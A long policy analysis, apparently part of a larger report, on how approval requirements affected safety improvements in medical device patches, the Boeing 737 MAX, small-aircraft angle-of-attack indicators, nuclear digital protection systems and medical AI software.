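### Security patches that did not need approval

Software makers regularly issue patches, small updates that close security holes. Many medical devices run on ordinary commercial software such as Microsoft Windows, so their makers have to decide whether installing a Microsoft patch counts as changing an approved product. A maker that thought every patch needed FDA review might leave a known hole open for months.

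In *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software* (January 2005), the FDA answered "usually not" to the question of whether a software patch needs review before installation. A Class II device would need a new 510(k) submission only in unlikely cases. For a Class III device, the company could normally install the patch and mention it in the annual report. The FDA wrote the guidance as answers to questions people had often asked its staff, which suggests that companies were already unsure.

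Some confusion remained four years later. The Conficker worm, a program that spreads between Windows computers, began circulating in November 2008. Researchers tracking it found 344 infected machines from one medical manufacturer, apparently workstations for viewing scans. Rodney Joffe, one of the researchers, telephoned the manufacturer, which told him that the FDA required 90 days' notice before anyone could patch the machines. In May 2009 Joffe told a congressional panel that government rules were preventing repairs, according to CBS News' *Feds' Red Tape Left Medical Devices Infected With Computer Virus*.

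No rule required 90 days' notice for ordinary patches. AuntMinnie's *Conficker worm highlights PACS cybersecurity issues* quotes Nick Mankovich, who was responsible for product security at Philips Healthcare, as calling the 90-day notice "misinformation". The manufacturer may have been thinking of the 510(k) process, which usually did not cover patches but requires a company to notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling a new or significantly changed device.

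The manufacturer may also have used the FDA as an excuse. Joffe found that it had not told any of the hospitals he contacted that their machines were infected, although a notice period would not have stopped it from telling them. It had also said that the machines were never supposed to be on a hospital network, because they ran an unpatched version of Windows. Joffe did not name the manufacturer, so outsiders could not check its account.

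In a November 2009 reminder, the FDA (2009) said it was "aware of misinterpretation of the regulations" and repeated that it typically did not need to review or approve software changes made for security reasons. This confirms that the mistaken belief was real and widespread enough for the agency to respond. But the reminder does not include the number of companies that held this belief or any example of a patch that a company delayed because of it. The Conficker case is the only specific example here, and it comes from one researcher's account of a telephone call.

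Delays also had other causes. Mankovich explained that a patch could interrupt a heart procedure if it made the equipment fail, so Philips had to test each one first. Some devices stayed in use for 10 to 12 years and could no longer run current software. The FDA requires companies to test their changes, so regulation contributes to the delay from testing, but the company does the testing itself and does not have to wait for a reviewer. The 2005 guidance said that most patches should not need clinical testing. It also told hospitals not to change devices without the manufacturer's advice, so a hospital could also be held up if its supplier had misunderstood the rules.

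A careful company could still find the rules confusing. Under the 2005 guidance, a patch for a Class III device needed prior approval if it changed the device's approved uses or if the manufacturer thought it would make the device less safe. In Guidant's case, the same regulation required prior approval for a change that made the device safer. The FDA says it treats most patches differently because they reduce the chance of a future security problem rather than correct a danger posed by the device itself. That distinction works for a security flaw that exposes patients' records, but it is harder to apply to one that would let an attacker change the dose from an infusion pump.

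The FDA addressed this difficulty in *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). A company first estimates how easily an attacker could use the security hole and how badly a patient could be hurt. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the patch is a routine improvement that the company does not have to report separately. For example, a company does not have to report closing an unused communication port if the device already prevents anyone from installing software remotely through it. A larger change, such as switching to a different operating system, may still require a filing.

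If the risk is not acceptable, the company normally has to report the fix. The FDA said it would not enforce that duty if nobody had been seriously hurt and the company warned its customers within 30 days, fixed the problem within 60, and belonged to an organisation that shares information about security threats. This gives the company a reason to act quickly and to tell its customers, which Guidant did not do. The policy is close to a safe harbour, but it covers only the reporting duty, and the FDA could still act against a dangerous device.

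Even after that, the FDA published a fact sheet rebutting the myth that manufacturers can't update their devices for security. The agency had been correcting versions of this mistake for more than a decade. In 2022 Congress went further and passed a law requiring companies that seek approval for new internet-connected devices to have a plan for supplying patches and to keep the devices secure after approval.

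### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers also have a reason to present a new product as a small change to an old one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a new version of an existing aircraft by amending the original certificate, without a nearly complete new investigation. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the agency can also waive some current requirements for a changed design if the maker shows an equivalent level of safety. Boeing used an amended certificate for the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that first flew in the 1960s.

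The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is high, the engines produce extra lift that makes the controls feel lighter, but federal rules require the controls to become harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing solved this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

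The final report of the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes notes from a Boeing meeting in June 2013. Staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a function that earlier 737s already had, and to keep the name MCAS for internal use. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed.

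These notes are better evidence of motive than anything known about Guidant's 2003 report. Boeing's staff wrote them for one another more than five years before the first crash, and gave the expected review as a reason for the description. However, the staff mentioned certification and training together, and training was probably the larger concern. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. The committee found that Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required it.

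Some FAA engineers knew about MCAS, but the version they first learned about operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. According to the statement of facts that Boeing accepted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, two of its technical pilots learned about the low-speed operation and did not tell the FAA group that decided on training. That group had already agreed to leave MCAS out of its report on the MAX, which it published in July 2017. Manuals and training materials for American airlines also omitted the system.

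In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after a faulty signal from a single sensor on each caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. The first flight's pilots had no description of MCAS in their manuals, so they had to work out what was happening while trying to control the aircraft. Boeing told airlines about the system in November 2018, four months before the second crash.

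The 2021 settlement was worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. It let Boeing avoid a trial, so no jury tested the statement of facts against the company. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud. His defence was that Boeing's engineers had not told him enough about the changes. The acquittal weakens the claim that he deliberately deceived the FAA, but it doesn't affect the 2013 meeting notes, which are about the company's earlier decision on how to describe the system.

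It is debatable whether MCAS was a safety feature. The rule about control forces exists to help pilots avoid a stall, so software that satisfies it has a safety purpose, even though this software proved dangerous. But Boeing needed MCAS, or something like it, to get the aircraft approved, so the case can't show that review discouraged the company from adopting it. The case does show that Boeing played down a function that reviewers needed to understand. A fuller review might have found the danger of relying on one sensor.

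The committee's investigation also covered a clearer example of a possible safety feature that Boeing did not adopt. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained to the company in 2019 that managers had rejected a system called synthetic airspeed for the MAX. The system calculates the aircraft's speed from several other measurements, so it can reveal that a sensor is giving false readings. Boeing already used a version on its 787. Ewbank said managers rejected the system for the MAX because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training.

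If Ewbank was right, this is close to a case of omission, since the system worked on another aircraft and Boeing left it out partly because of the consequences of review. But cost was also a reason, and there is no way to tell whether Boeing would have fitted the system without the prospect of extra training. It is also uncertain whether the system would have prevented the crashes. Ewbank complained after both crashes, but he was describing discussions from years earlier and had little to gain by criticising his employer.

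Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 with a law that tightened certification. Elias notes that the law repealed two provisions from 2018 that had directed the FAA to streamline certification and reduce delays. It also requires manufacturers to tell the agency about any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilots. A company must therefore disclose a function like MCAS whether or not it calls the function new.

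### Optional safety equipment for small aircraft

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. An angle-of-attack indicator measures this angle directly, and military aircraft and airliners have used such instruments for decades. Most small aircraft show the pilot only the speed, which is an indirect guide because the stalling speed rises with the aircraft's weight and in a steep turn. Loss of control, often after a stall, is the leading cause of fatal accidents in small private aircraft.

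The owner of a small aircraft could add an indicator only after somebody had obtained FAA approval for the design and its installation. When the agency simplified the process in February 2014, it said that the effort and cost of approval had limited the use of these indicators. The FAA said this while launching a reform, but its admission is more specific than the FDA's remarks about drug factories because it concerns one kind of safety feature. The FAA also attributed the limited use directly to the approval process, rather than reporting what companies had told it.

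Amateur-built aircraft provide some support for the FAA's explanation. They fly under experimental certificates, so their instruments do not need the same design approval, and their owners could buy inexpensive indicators well before 2014. The technology was therefore available at a price some private pilots would pay. The comparison is imperfect because people who build their own aircraft may be unusually interested in new equipment and can install it themselves.

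Under the 2014 policy, a manufacturer designs the indicator to an industry standard and sends the FAA a statement that it has done so. One FAA office handles all the applications, which should make decisions more consistent. Pilots can't use the indicator in place of required instruments. In 2016 the FAA extended a similar approach to other optional safety equipment whose failure would have only minor consequences. Elias describes a broader change to the rules for small aircraft, made in December 2016, that relies on industry standards the FAA has accepted.

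The policy probably made indicators cheaper and easier to sell. Manufacturers, including Garmin, soon offered them for ordinary small aircraft, which is consistent with the approval process having held these products back. However, there seems to be no reliable count of how many owners installed one because of the policy. There is also no good evidence of the policy's effect on accidents, because pilot training, other new instruments and the amount of flying all changed over the same years, and accident records don't include the stalls that indicators helped pilots avoid.

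The limit on the consequences of failure matters for anyone who wants to copy this approach. An indicator that fails gives a pilot wrong information, which other instruments may contradict, whereas MCAS would never have qualified because it could move the tail.

### Concealment, mistaken beliefs and the real cost of approval

A faster review would probably not have made Guidant honest about the Prizm 2. Even if the FDA had approved the sleeve the day Guidant applied, applying would still have revealed that thousands of older devices had a fault. A regulator can't promise to ignore that information, because protecting people with the older devices is one of the main reasons for wanting it. It can let the company install the fix immediately, so that disclosure doesn't delay the fix, but the company will still face the consequences of the original fault.

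Heavier penalties are the more obvious response, but they can lead a company to omit a new safeguard instead of disclosing it. That is less likely when the company is correcting a known fault, because leaving the fault in place exposes it to worse lawsuits. Guidant's penalty had a different weakness. The sentence came more than seven years after the false report, and Boston Scientific had bought the company by then. Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, two doctors who had treated the student who died, told the court that Boston Scientific's shareholders would bear the whole fine.

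Mistaken beliefs should be much easier to correct, because the regulator only has to explain an existing rule, but the history of security patches suggests that one explanation is not enough. The FDA's guidance was not binding and used words such as "usually" and "typically", so companies still bore the risk of misjudging an exceptional patch. The 2016 guidance was more useful because it gave companies worked examples and a method for deciding. The FDA's publications do not record when companies issued patches before and after each clarification, so they cannot be used to measure how much the mistake had mattered.

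Where approval really is expensive, as it was for angle-of-attack indicators, the regulator can lower the expense only by changing the process, not by explaining it more clearly. Whether it should do so depends on what the process achieves. A full review of an optional instrument added substantial cost and probably little safety. The simulator training Boeing wanted to avoid was also expensive, and dropping the requirement would have removed much of the company's reason to play down MCAS. But pilots needed to know how to respond when the system failed, and the FAA required simulator training before it let airlines fly the MAX again in 2020.

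## Nuclear reactors: digital protection systems and features left uncredited

Most American nuclear plants started up before 1990 and may run for 60 years or more, so their owners can modernise safety equipment only by changing an already licensed plant. For about 30 years, owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, have broadly agreed that computers could improve the equipment that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. But when the NRC (2026) approved a major upgrade at the Limerick plant in January, it noted that much of the operating fleet still relied on analogue controls. Owners have long blamed this on unpredictable reviews, and NRC staff have partly agreed.

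### What digital protection improves

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as pressure, temperature and power, and inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction when one of them passes a limit. A companion system starts the emergency cooling. A typical protection system has four separate channels, each with its own sensors, and acts when any two detect that a limit has been passed, so one broken channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.

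In older plants the channels consist of relays and analogue circuits, which technicians test by hand at set intervals. A worn part can go unnoticed until the next test, and a technician's mistake during the test may shut down the reactor or start the emergency cooling. A digital system checks itself continuously and reports a failed part, so it needs fewer manual tests.

*Agency-wide Digital Instrumentation and Controls Action Plan to Improve Regulatory Processes* (2016), a draft plan by NRC staff, lists higher reliability and fewer chances for human error among the benefits of digital systems. It also reports that ageing equipment was causing more problems. In 2013, emergency shutdowns caused by failures of safety equipment were becoming more frequent, as were accidental starts of emergency systems. Most such events harm nobody, but each one stresses the plant and gives something else a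 chance to go wrong.

Owners also want digital systems because the old ones are expensive to maintain and spare parts for them are hard to find. Like sensors in drug factories, digital systems are only partly a safety feature.

### How one software fault can defeat four channels

Four channels protect against independent failures, but not against a fault they all share. Suppose, with invented figures, that each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and that the reactor shuts down as long as two channels work. If the failures are independent, three or more channels fail on the same demand about four times in a billion. Now suppose all four run the same program, and a rare combination of readings triggers a fault in it once in 100,000 demands. The shared fault is 2,500 times as likely to prevent a shutdown as the independent failures are, and adding a fifth channel with the same program would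 not reduce that risk.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, in 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 lost its main and backup navigation computers within a fraction of a second of each other because both ran the same faulty code.

Testing gives less reassurance about software than about an analogue circuit. The circuit's output changes smoothly, so engineers can test it at a sample of readings and trust it in between, but a program may work at 300 and 302 degrees and fail at 301. Benner and Arndt (2021), who both worked on digital systems at the NRC, explain in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure and where it goes* that the agency therefore began to examine how a company had developed its software as well as how the finished product performed. (I&C stands for instrumentation and control.) This is a sensible response, but it makes the result of a review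 harder to predict, because there is no obvious standard for how careful the programming must be.

In 1993 the NRC's commissioners set a policy on common-cause software failures. An applicant must analyze what would happen if such a failure occurred during each accident in the plant's safety report. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection that is unlikely to suffer the same fault. It also needs manual controls independent of the safety computers. The commissioners thought such failures unlikely, so they allowed realistic rather than worst-case assumptions in the analysis. They also let equipment outside the safety class serve as the backup if its quality was good enough.

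In 1994 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, to study digital systems in nuclear plants. The council's committee concluded in 1997 that the agency was right to treat common-mode software failure as credible and to require diverse protection. But it also listed case-by-case licensing among eight issues that needed attention.

British engineers dealt with the same hazard at Sizewell B, a reactor that began generating in 1995. They gave it a computer-based main protection system and a second system that does not rely on software. The technology was therefore available in the 1990s, at least for a new plant, and the British, like the Americans, wanted a backup.

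The dispute in the United States was mostly about how much proof an owner had to provide. Under NRC guidance, an owner could rule out a common-cause software failure by building in enough diversity or by showing that the device was simple enough to test completely. A device with 20 on-off inputs and no memory has about a million possible input combinations, which a test rig can work through, but one with 100 inputs has about 10^30, which is too many to test. In *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization* (Nuclear Energy Insider, around 2016), John Connelly, an engineering manager at the plant owner Exelon, complained that the guidance treated software failure as certain unless the owner proved otherwise.

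### The rule that lets owners approve their own changes

The NRC rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets an owner change a plant without prior approval if the change passes eight tests. The owner does the analysis and keeps a record, which NRC inspectors may examine later. Under some of the tests, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. Under another, it must not create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the plant's safety report. If the change fails any test, the owner must submit a full filing for a licence amendment, and the NRC decides whether to grant it.

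This rule is more favourable to improvements than the one that applied to Guidant's defibrillator, which covered any change affecting safety, even for the better. A new part that only makes a reactor safer passes all eight tests. However, a large improvement on one test can't make up for failing another. A digital protection system may greatly reduce everyday failures and still need an amendment, because it could lose all four channels at once, a failure that the safety report for an analogue plant doesn't cover.

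Changes to equipment outside the safety class seldom raised this problem. In the 1990s Exelon began upgrading the controls for feeding water to the reactor at four plants, including Limerick, under 50.59. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, reported that owners had largely finished digitising such systems by 2018. Over the same years, these companies adopted similar technology where they could approve the change themselves, but mostly held back where they needed the NRC's permission.

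The comparison suggests that review discouraged upgrades, but owners also had other reasons to favour equipment outside the safety class. That equipment is cheaper to replace, and a fault in the feedwater controls can stop a plant from earning money. Connelly said that moving from analogue to digital systems had reduced the output lost to unplanned outages by 95%. A protection system does nothing visible for most of its life, so owners would have had less reason to replace it even without a review.

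Using 50.59 was also risky because an owner who wrongly decided that a change needed no permission might learn this from an inspector after installing the equipment. NRC's *Integrated Action Plan to Modernize Digital Instrumentation and Controls Regulatory Infrastructure* (2017) reported that several owners had improperly performed or documented their analyses of digital changes. Companies told the agency that regulatory uncertainty made them hesitant to use the rule. Better guidance would reduce the risk, but the owners' mistakes also gave the NRC a reason not to rely on their judgement.

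### Long reviews and two rounds of reform

Duke Energy converted the protection systems of its three Oconee reactors in South Carolina to digital between 2011 and 2013. According to NEI, a trade group with an interest in making the review look slow, the NRC took five years to review the project. That figure does not separate the time the NRC spent working from the time it spent waiting for Duke. Even so, another owner planning a similar project would have had to allow for a wait that long.

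In November 2006, an industry panel told the NRC's commissioners that it was worried about owners' ability to license digital safety systems. NEI said the guidance had to improve if owners were to replace their ageing equipment. The NRC responded with a project that ran from 2008 to 2011, in which seven working groups wrote interim guidance on subjects such as common-cause failure, cybersecurity and the contents of an application. Benner and Arndt acknowledge that the project concentrated on technical problems expected in new reactors rather than on improving the licensing process.

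The Diablo Canyon plant in California tried out the new guidance on applications. The NRC took from October 2011 to December 2016 to approve the plant's digital protection system, and by then the owner had announced plans to close Diablo Canyon.

The NRC staff made the agency's clearest admission in their draft plan of January 2016. They wrote that companies wanted the safety and reliability benefits of digital systems, but that some were "hesitant to pursue licensing actions" unless uncertainty fell. This is stronger evidence than the FDA's 2004 remark about drug factories, because the NRC staff stated the hesitation as a fact and tied it to one kind of safety equipment. They still had to rely on owners to explain their own motives, and they considered the NRC's review guidance adequate. But they also conceded that the trial of the application guidance had shown they did not need all the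 information they had been requesting.

In the same plan, the staff partly blamed applicants. In several reviews of new reactors, companies had proposed novel technology or designs "not sufficiently justified from a safety perspective". Some had tried to show that they met the requirements by using hardware and software details before they had enough design information, and then had to change the design or go through a much longer review. The newer systems also connected equipment that older plants kept apart, so reviewers had to check, as a safety review should, whether a fault in the ordinary controls could set off safety equipment by mistake.

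The commissioners ordered a second round of reform, which produced most of its results between 2018 and 2020:

- In May 2018 the NRC explained how an owner could use a written assessment of a device's design, quality and operating history to show that common software failure was unlikely enough for the change to go ahead under 50.59. The guidance was meant for less critical equipment, such as chillers, relays and the support systems of emergency diesel generators.
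- In December 2018 it offered a new process for larger upgrades, with one submission instead of two and a decision earlier in the design work.
- In July 2020 it endorsed industry guidance on applying 50.59 to digital changes.
- By January 2021 it had revised its guidance on common software failure so that the depth of review depended on how important the equipment was to safety.

Connelly said that under the old process, approval came only after the factory test, when the owner had already spent a large sum. Suppose, hypothetically, that an owner has spent $30 million by the time the design is settled and $80 million by the factory test, and that there is a 20% chance of an objection that makes the work worthless. The earlier decision, made when the design is settled, cuts the expected loss from $16 million to $6 million, even though the NRC's standard and the chance of an objection stay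 the same.

Benner and Arndt report widespread use of the May 2018 guidance and say owners considered it vital for replacing obsolete equipment. This fits the view that the need for approval had been holding back smaller safety upgrades. But nobody seems to have published counts of these upgrades before and after 2018, and some of the increase would probably have happened without the guidance because the old parts were wearing out.

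### What happened to the large applications

Larger upgrades still needed an amendment. The table shows three applications that owners filed after the new process began.

| Plant | Equipment to be replaced | Filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterford, Louisiana | Computers that check how close the reactor core is to its limits | August 2020 | NRC approved it in August 2021 |
| Turkey Point, Florida | Protection system, emergency-system controls and neutron instruments | July 2022 | Owner suspended it in June 2023 and withdrew it in June 2024 |
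| Limerick, Pennsylvania | Three analogue safety systems, merged into one digital system | September 2022 | NRC approved it in January 2026 |

Waterford was probably the easiest case, because its old computers were already digital and the owner was replacing them with newer ones.

Slow review is a poor explanation for the end of the Turkey Point project, because the application had been with the NRC for only 11 months when the owner, Florida Power & Light, suspended it. Dorman (2023), then the NRC's senior staff official, reported in *Annual Update on Activities to Modernize the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Digital* that unforeseen problems with the supply of materials had led the company to plan a smaller project, and that it expected to file a revised application in December 2023. Instead, the company sent a letter, *Withdrawal of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274* (2024),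 saying that it had "decided not to proceed with it at this time". The letter does not explain why.

The short supply of qualified digital equipment is a wider problem. Benner and Arndt note that few plants buy digital equipment made specifically for nuclear use, so manufacturers have little reason to go through the long process of qualifying it. The NRC's qualification requirements contribute to this shortage, but reviewing each plant's application faster would not solve it.

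The NRC's review of Limerick took three years and three months. Its approval letter, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 letters in which the owner, Constellation, supplemented its application. The NRC had planned to finish in March 2024 and then moved the date to October 2024.

Constellation caused some of the delay itself. In May 2023 it told the NRC that the design needed more rounds of refinement, and it put off the first installation by a year. In September 2023 it had to replace the whole application because it had mistakenly put confidential information in the public version. But the approval came 14 months after the revised date. Constellation sent no supplements from late June 2024 to early February 2025, a gap that began just before the revised date, and the public record does not make clear who was waiting for whom. Merging three safety systems was also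 new, which may have lengthened the review. The first medical devices of their kind face longer reviews too.

The approval gave Constellation some of what owners had been asking for. It can finish testing key hardware against earthquakes and electromagnetic interference after the approval, but must do so before restarting the reactor with the new system. It can also drop several periodic tests that the old equipment required. Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the project at $167 million and expects better reliability and fault diagnosis. According to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, the company will install the system in phases, so it will take time to find out whether those benefits appear.

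If review had been the main obstacle to large upgrades, the reforms should have led to a wave of applications. NRC's *Modernizing the Regulatory Infrastructure for Digital I&C*, a web page last reviewed in February 2025, says only that owners had begun making upgrades that need amendments. Money is a likely reason there weren't more. Around 2016, owners were struggling with low power prices, and NEI calculated that the cost of nuclear generation had risen by 28% in 12 years. In a Nuclear Energy Insider survey from the same period, 39% of nuclear companies named slow regulatory progress as the biggest challenge to going digital. That is a large share, but most companies did not name it, although they could have blamed the regulator without harming themselves.

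Owners may also have been waiting to see how Limerick fared. If so, the approval should encourage them, but the time it took may not.

### Executive Order 14300 and the position in late 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and set deadlines for specified licensing decisions. Limerick's application had already been under review for two years and eight months, so the order cannot explain why Constellation applied, though it may have sped up the approval.

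A fixed deadline makes the length of a review more predictable, which should help a company planning an upgrade around a refuelling shutdown. It does not make the NRC's demands for evidence more predictable. If the NRC is running out of time, it might also reject an incomplete application that it would otherwise have helped the company finish.

In July 2026 the NRC published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposals in it that matter most for digital protection concern section 50.59. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes two changes to that section. One would let owners use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. The other would let owners with an acceptable checking programme change some methods of analysis without the NRC review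 now required.

The first change would help an owner who can show that a digital system is more reliable overall. But Nuclear News does not mention removing the separate test for malfunctions with a different result, which a shared software fault makes hard to pass. In June, the NRC (2026) had endorsed a risk-based alternative to the 50.59 criteria, but it is designed around a newer licensing method that today's operating plants did not use.

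In September, the NRC proposed another rule that would reduce routine reporting and change how it imposes new requirements on existing plants (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). By then, the agency had nearly finished proposing the rules that the order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Owners still have to wait for the final versions.

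In November 2026 the NRC proposed to remove wording from its digital guidance that seemed to bar owners from using 50.59 to install digital protection systems, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The agency said the wording "gave a mistaken impression" that the guidance restricted such changes.

This resembles the confusion over security patches for medical devices, when companies believed they needed an approval that the FDA did not require. If the NRC is right, some owners may have filed full applications unnecessarily, or given up on upgrades they could have approved themselves. But the owners had better grounds for their belief than the device maker that cited a 90-day notice. The 2018 guidance was written for less critical equipment, and Connelly, who chaired an NEI task force on these issues, had said that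 safety systems generally could not use 50.59. The NRC is also under orders to loosen its rules, which may give it a reason to describe an old restriction as a misunderstanding.

If the draft becomes final, an owner could use its own analysis to justify replacing the system that shuts down its reactor, and the NRC might not examine that analysis until an inspection afterwards. That would remove most of the review uncertainty owners face before installation. It would also mean relying more on a kind of analysis that several owners had done badly less than ten years earlier.

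### Why plants have safety equipment they do not rely on

Owners can also add helpful equipment and leave it uncredited. Equipment that the formal safety analysis relies on usually has to survive earthquakes, come from suppliers with approved quality controls and pass regular tests. If it breaks, the owner may have only a few days under the licence to repair it before the reactor has to shut down. A pump costs much less to own if the analysis does not depend on it, so a designer who has already shown that the plant is safe without the pump has little reason to claim credit for it.

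Suppose, with invented figures, that a credited cooling system fails on one demand in 1,000, and that an uncredited backup with no parts in common works 95% of the time. Both would fail on one demand in 20,000, so the backup makes a loss of cooling 20 times less likely. But if the NRC is satisfied with one in 1,000, the owner gains nothing by claiming credit for the backup. Claiming credit could also force the plant to shut down while the backup is under repair. Five days of shutdown a year, at $1 million a day in lost sales, would cost $5 million.

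As with the AI company's uncredited monitor, the danger is neglect. If the owner maintains the backup so poorly that it works only half the time, both systems fail on one demand in 2,000. The real risk is then ten times what it was, but the safety case still gives a figure of one in 1,000, so nobody reading it would notice the increase.

Limerick has equipment that nearly fits this description. Schumacher, an engineer on the project, describes the design in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (2024). The new digital protection system is in the safety class. A second system, which provides some of the same protection by different means, runs on the plant's ordinary control equipment, as do new aids that automate some operator tasks. Constellation also moved an older backup for controlling the nuclear reaction out of the safety class.

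The NRC knew about all of this and approved the reclassification and the use of the operator aids. The second protection system also gets partial credit, because the 1993 policy allows equipment outside the safety class to address the concern about common software failure. There is no sign that Constellation chose the arrangement to avoid review. A backup has to differ from the system it backs up, and using ordinary control equipment is a practical way to make it different.

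The NRC checks whether equipment outside the safety class could interfere with safety systems, and a separate maintenance rule requires owners to monitor some of this equipment, including any that operators use in emergency procedures. This should catch some of the neglect in the example above.

The agency goes further with reactors such as Westinghouse's AP1000. That design uses gravity, stored water and other passive means to cool the reactor in an accident, and its formal safety analysis depends on them. It also has ordinary pumps and diesel generators that would normally act first. Under a policy developed in the 1990s, the designer must identify which of these ordinary systems matter most to overall risk, and the NRC can then set expectations for their reliability without applying all the rules for safety equipment. The designer therefore risks less by disclosing a useful backup, and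 the regulator has some assurance that it will work.

The proposed rule of July 2026 could give developers another reason to keep equipment out of the safety class. It would let a developer start building parts of a plant that are not significant to safety once the NRC has accepted the application for review, without waiting for a construction permit. Nuclear News reports that some developers want to start building early. In response to the rule, a developer could separate the reactor from the rest of the plant so thoroughly that a fault in the turbine hall can't affect it, which would be an improvement. It could also give a useful backup no safety role on paper, so that construction can begin sooner.

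## Medical AI: products designed to stay outside FDA review

The NRC reviews a reactor even if its owner gives a useful backup system no formal safety role. Makers of medical software, however, can sometimes avoid FDA review entirely by changing what the software does or its stated purpose. American AI developers already need the FDA's permission to sell many of their medical products, so medicine offers early evidence of how developers respond to such a requirement.

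By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none used generative AI, which writes text or makes images, according to MedTech Dive. Generative health tools are on sale, but Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so companies were concentrating on uses such as administrative work until the FDA made its requirements clear.

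Friedman is a lawyer in this field and sees many companies' plans, so the remark is good evidence that companies stay outside FDA review and wait for others to go first. It does not show that they give up safety features, because a tool that fills in forms has little need for an alarm.

### What makes software a medical device

American law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The same code can therefore be a device or not, depending on how its maker describes it. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a company may say that tracking sleep and exercise can help people live well with anxiety, but it loses the exemption if it says that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder.

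In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. One is clinical decision support, which helps doctors and nurses choose a diagnosis or treatment. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list four conditions that the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors, such as a heart trace.
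- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and published guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Congress also decided that software is not legally a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease. The FDA also does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even those that are legally devices.

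The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026. Software that gives a single specific recommendation still fails the third condition, but the agency no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency also stopped excluding software for urgent decisions under the third condition, although it still considers urgency under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the changes helpful but not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

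The FDA's revision of its wellness guidance was a sharper reversal. In mid-2025 the agency had said, in a warning letter and then a safety notice, that products estimating blood pressure were medical devices. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that a wearable can now report blood pressure without review if the maker intends it strictly for wellness and meets several other conditions. A company that dropped the feature after the warning letter could have learned about six months later that it might have been allowed to keep it.

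The warning letter concerned a measurement rather than a safeguard, but it shows how hard the boundary is to predict. The FDA issued both revised documents, neither of which is binding, without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size.

### Urgent alerts and risk scores

A small change to hospital software can bring it under FDA review. The table illustrates this with four pairs of FDA examples from Faruq and Deoras's presentation.

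| Purpose | Version the FDA does not intend to regulate | Version that needs review |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts a patient's future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a course of care for chronic pain | Recommends care for acute pain after an injury |
| Lung transplants | Estimates the risk of death after 90 days and one year | Predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements, to guide immediate care |
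| Radiology reports | Summarises the radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Does the same but also analyses the scan |

In the first three pairs, the version that needs review is the one that could prevent the most immediate harm. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likewise a device even if the software uses only the patient's record. A developer that wants to avoid review therefore has a reason to leave out the alarm or predict risk over a longer period.

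The radiology example involves a different kind of safeguard. Suppose a company's software drafts reports from the radiologist's notes, and an engineer proposes checking each draft against the scan in case the radiologist has missed something. The check would bring the software under FDA review because it would analyse an image. The company could avoid review by leaving out the check and continuing to rely on the notes.

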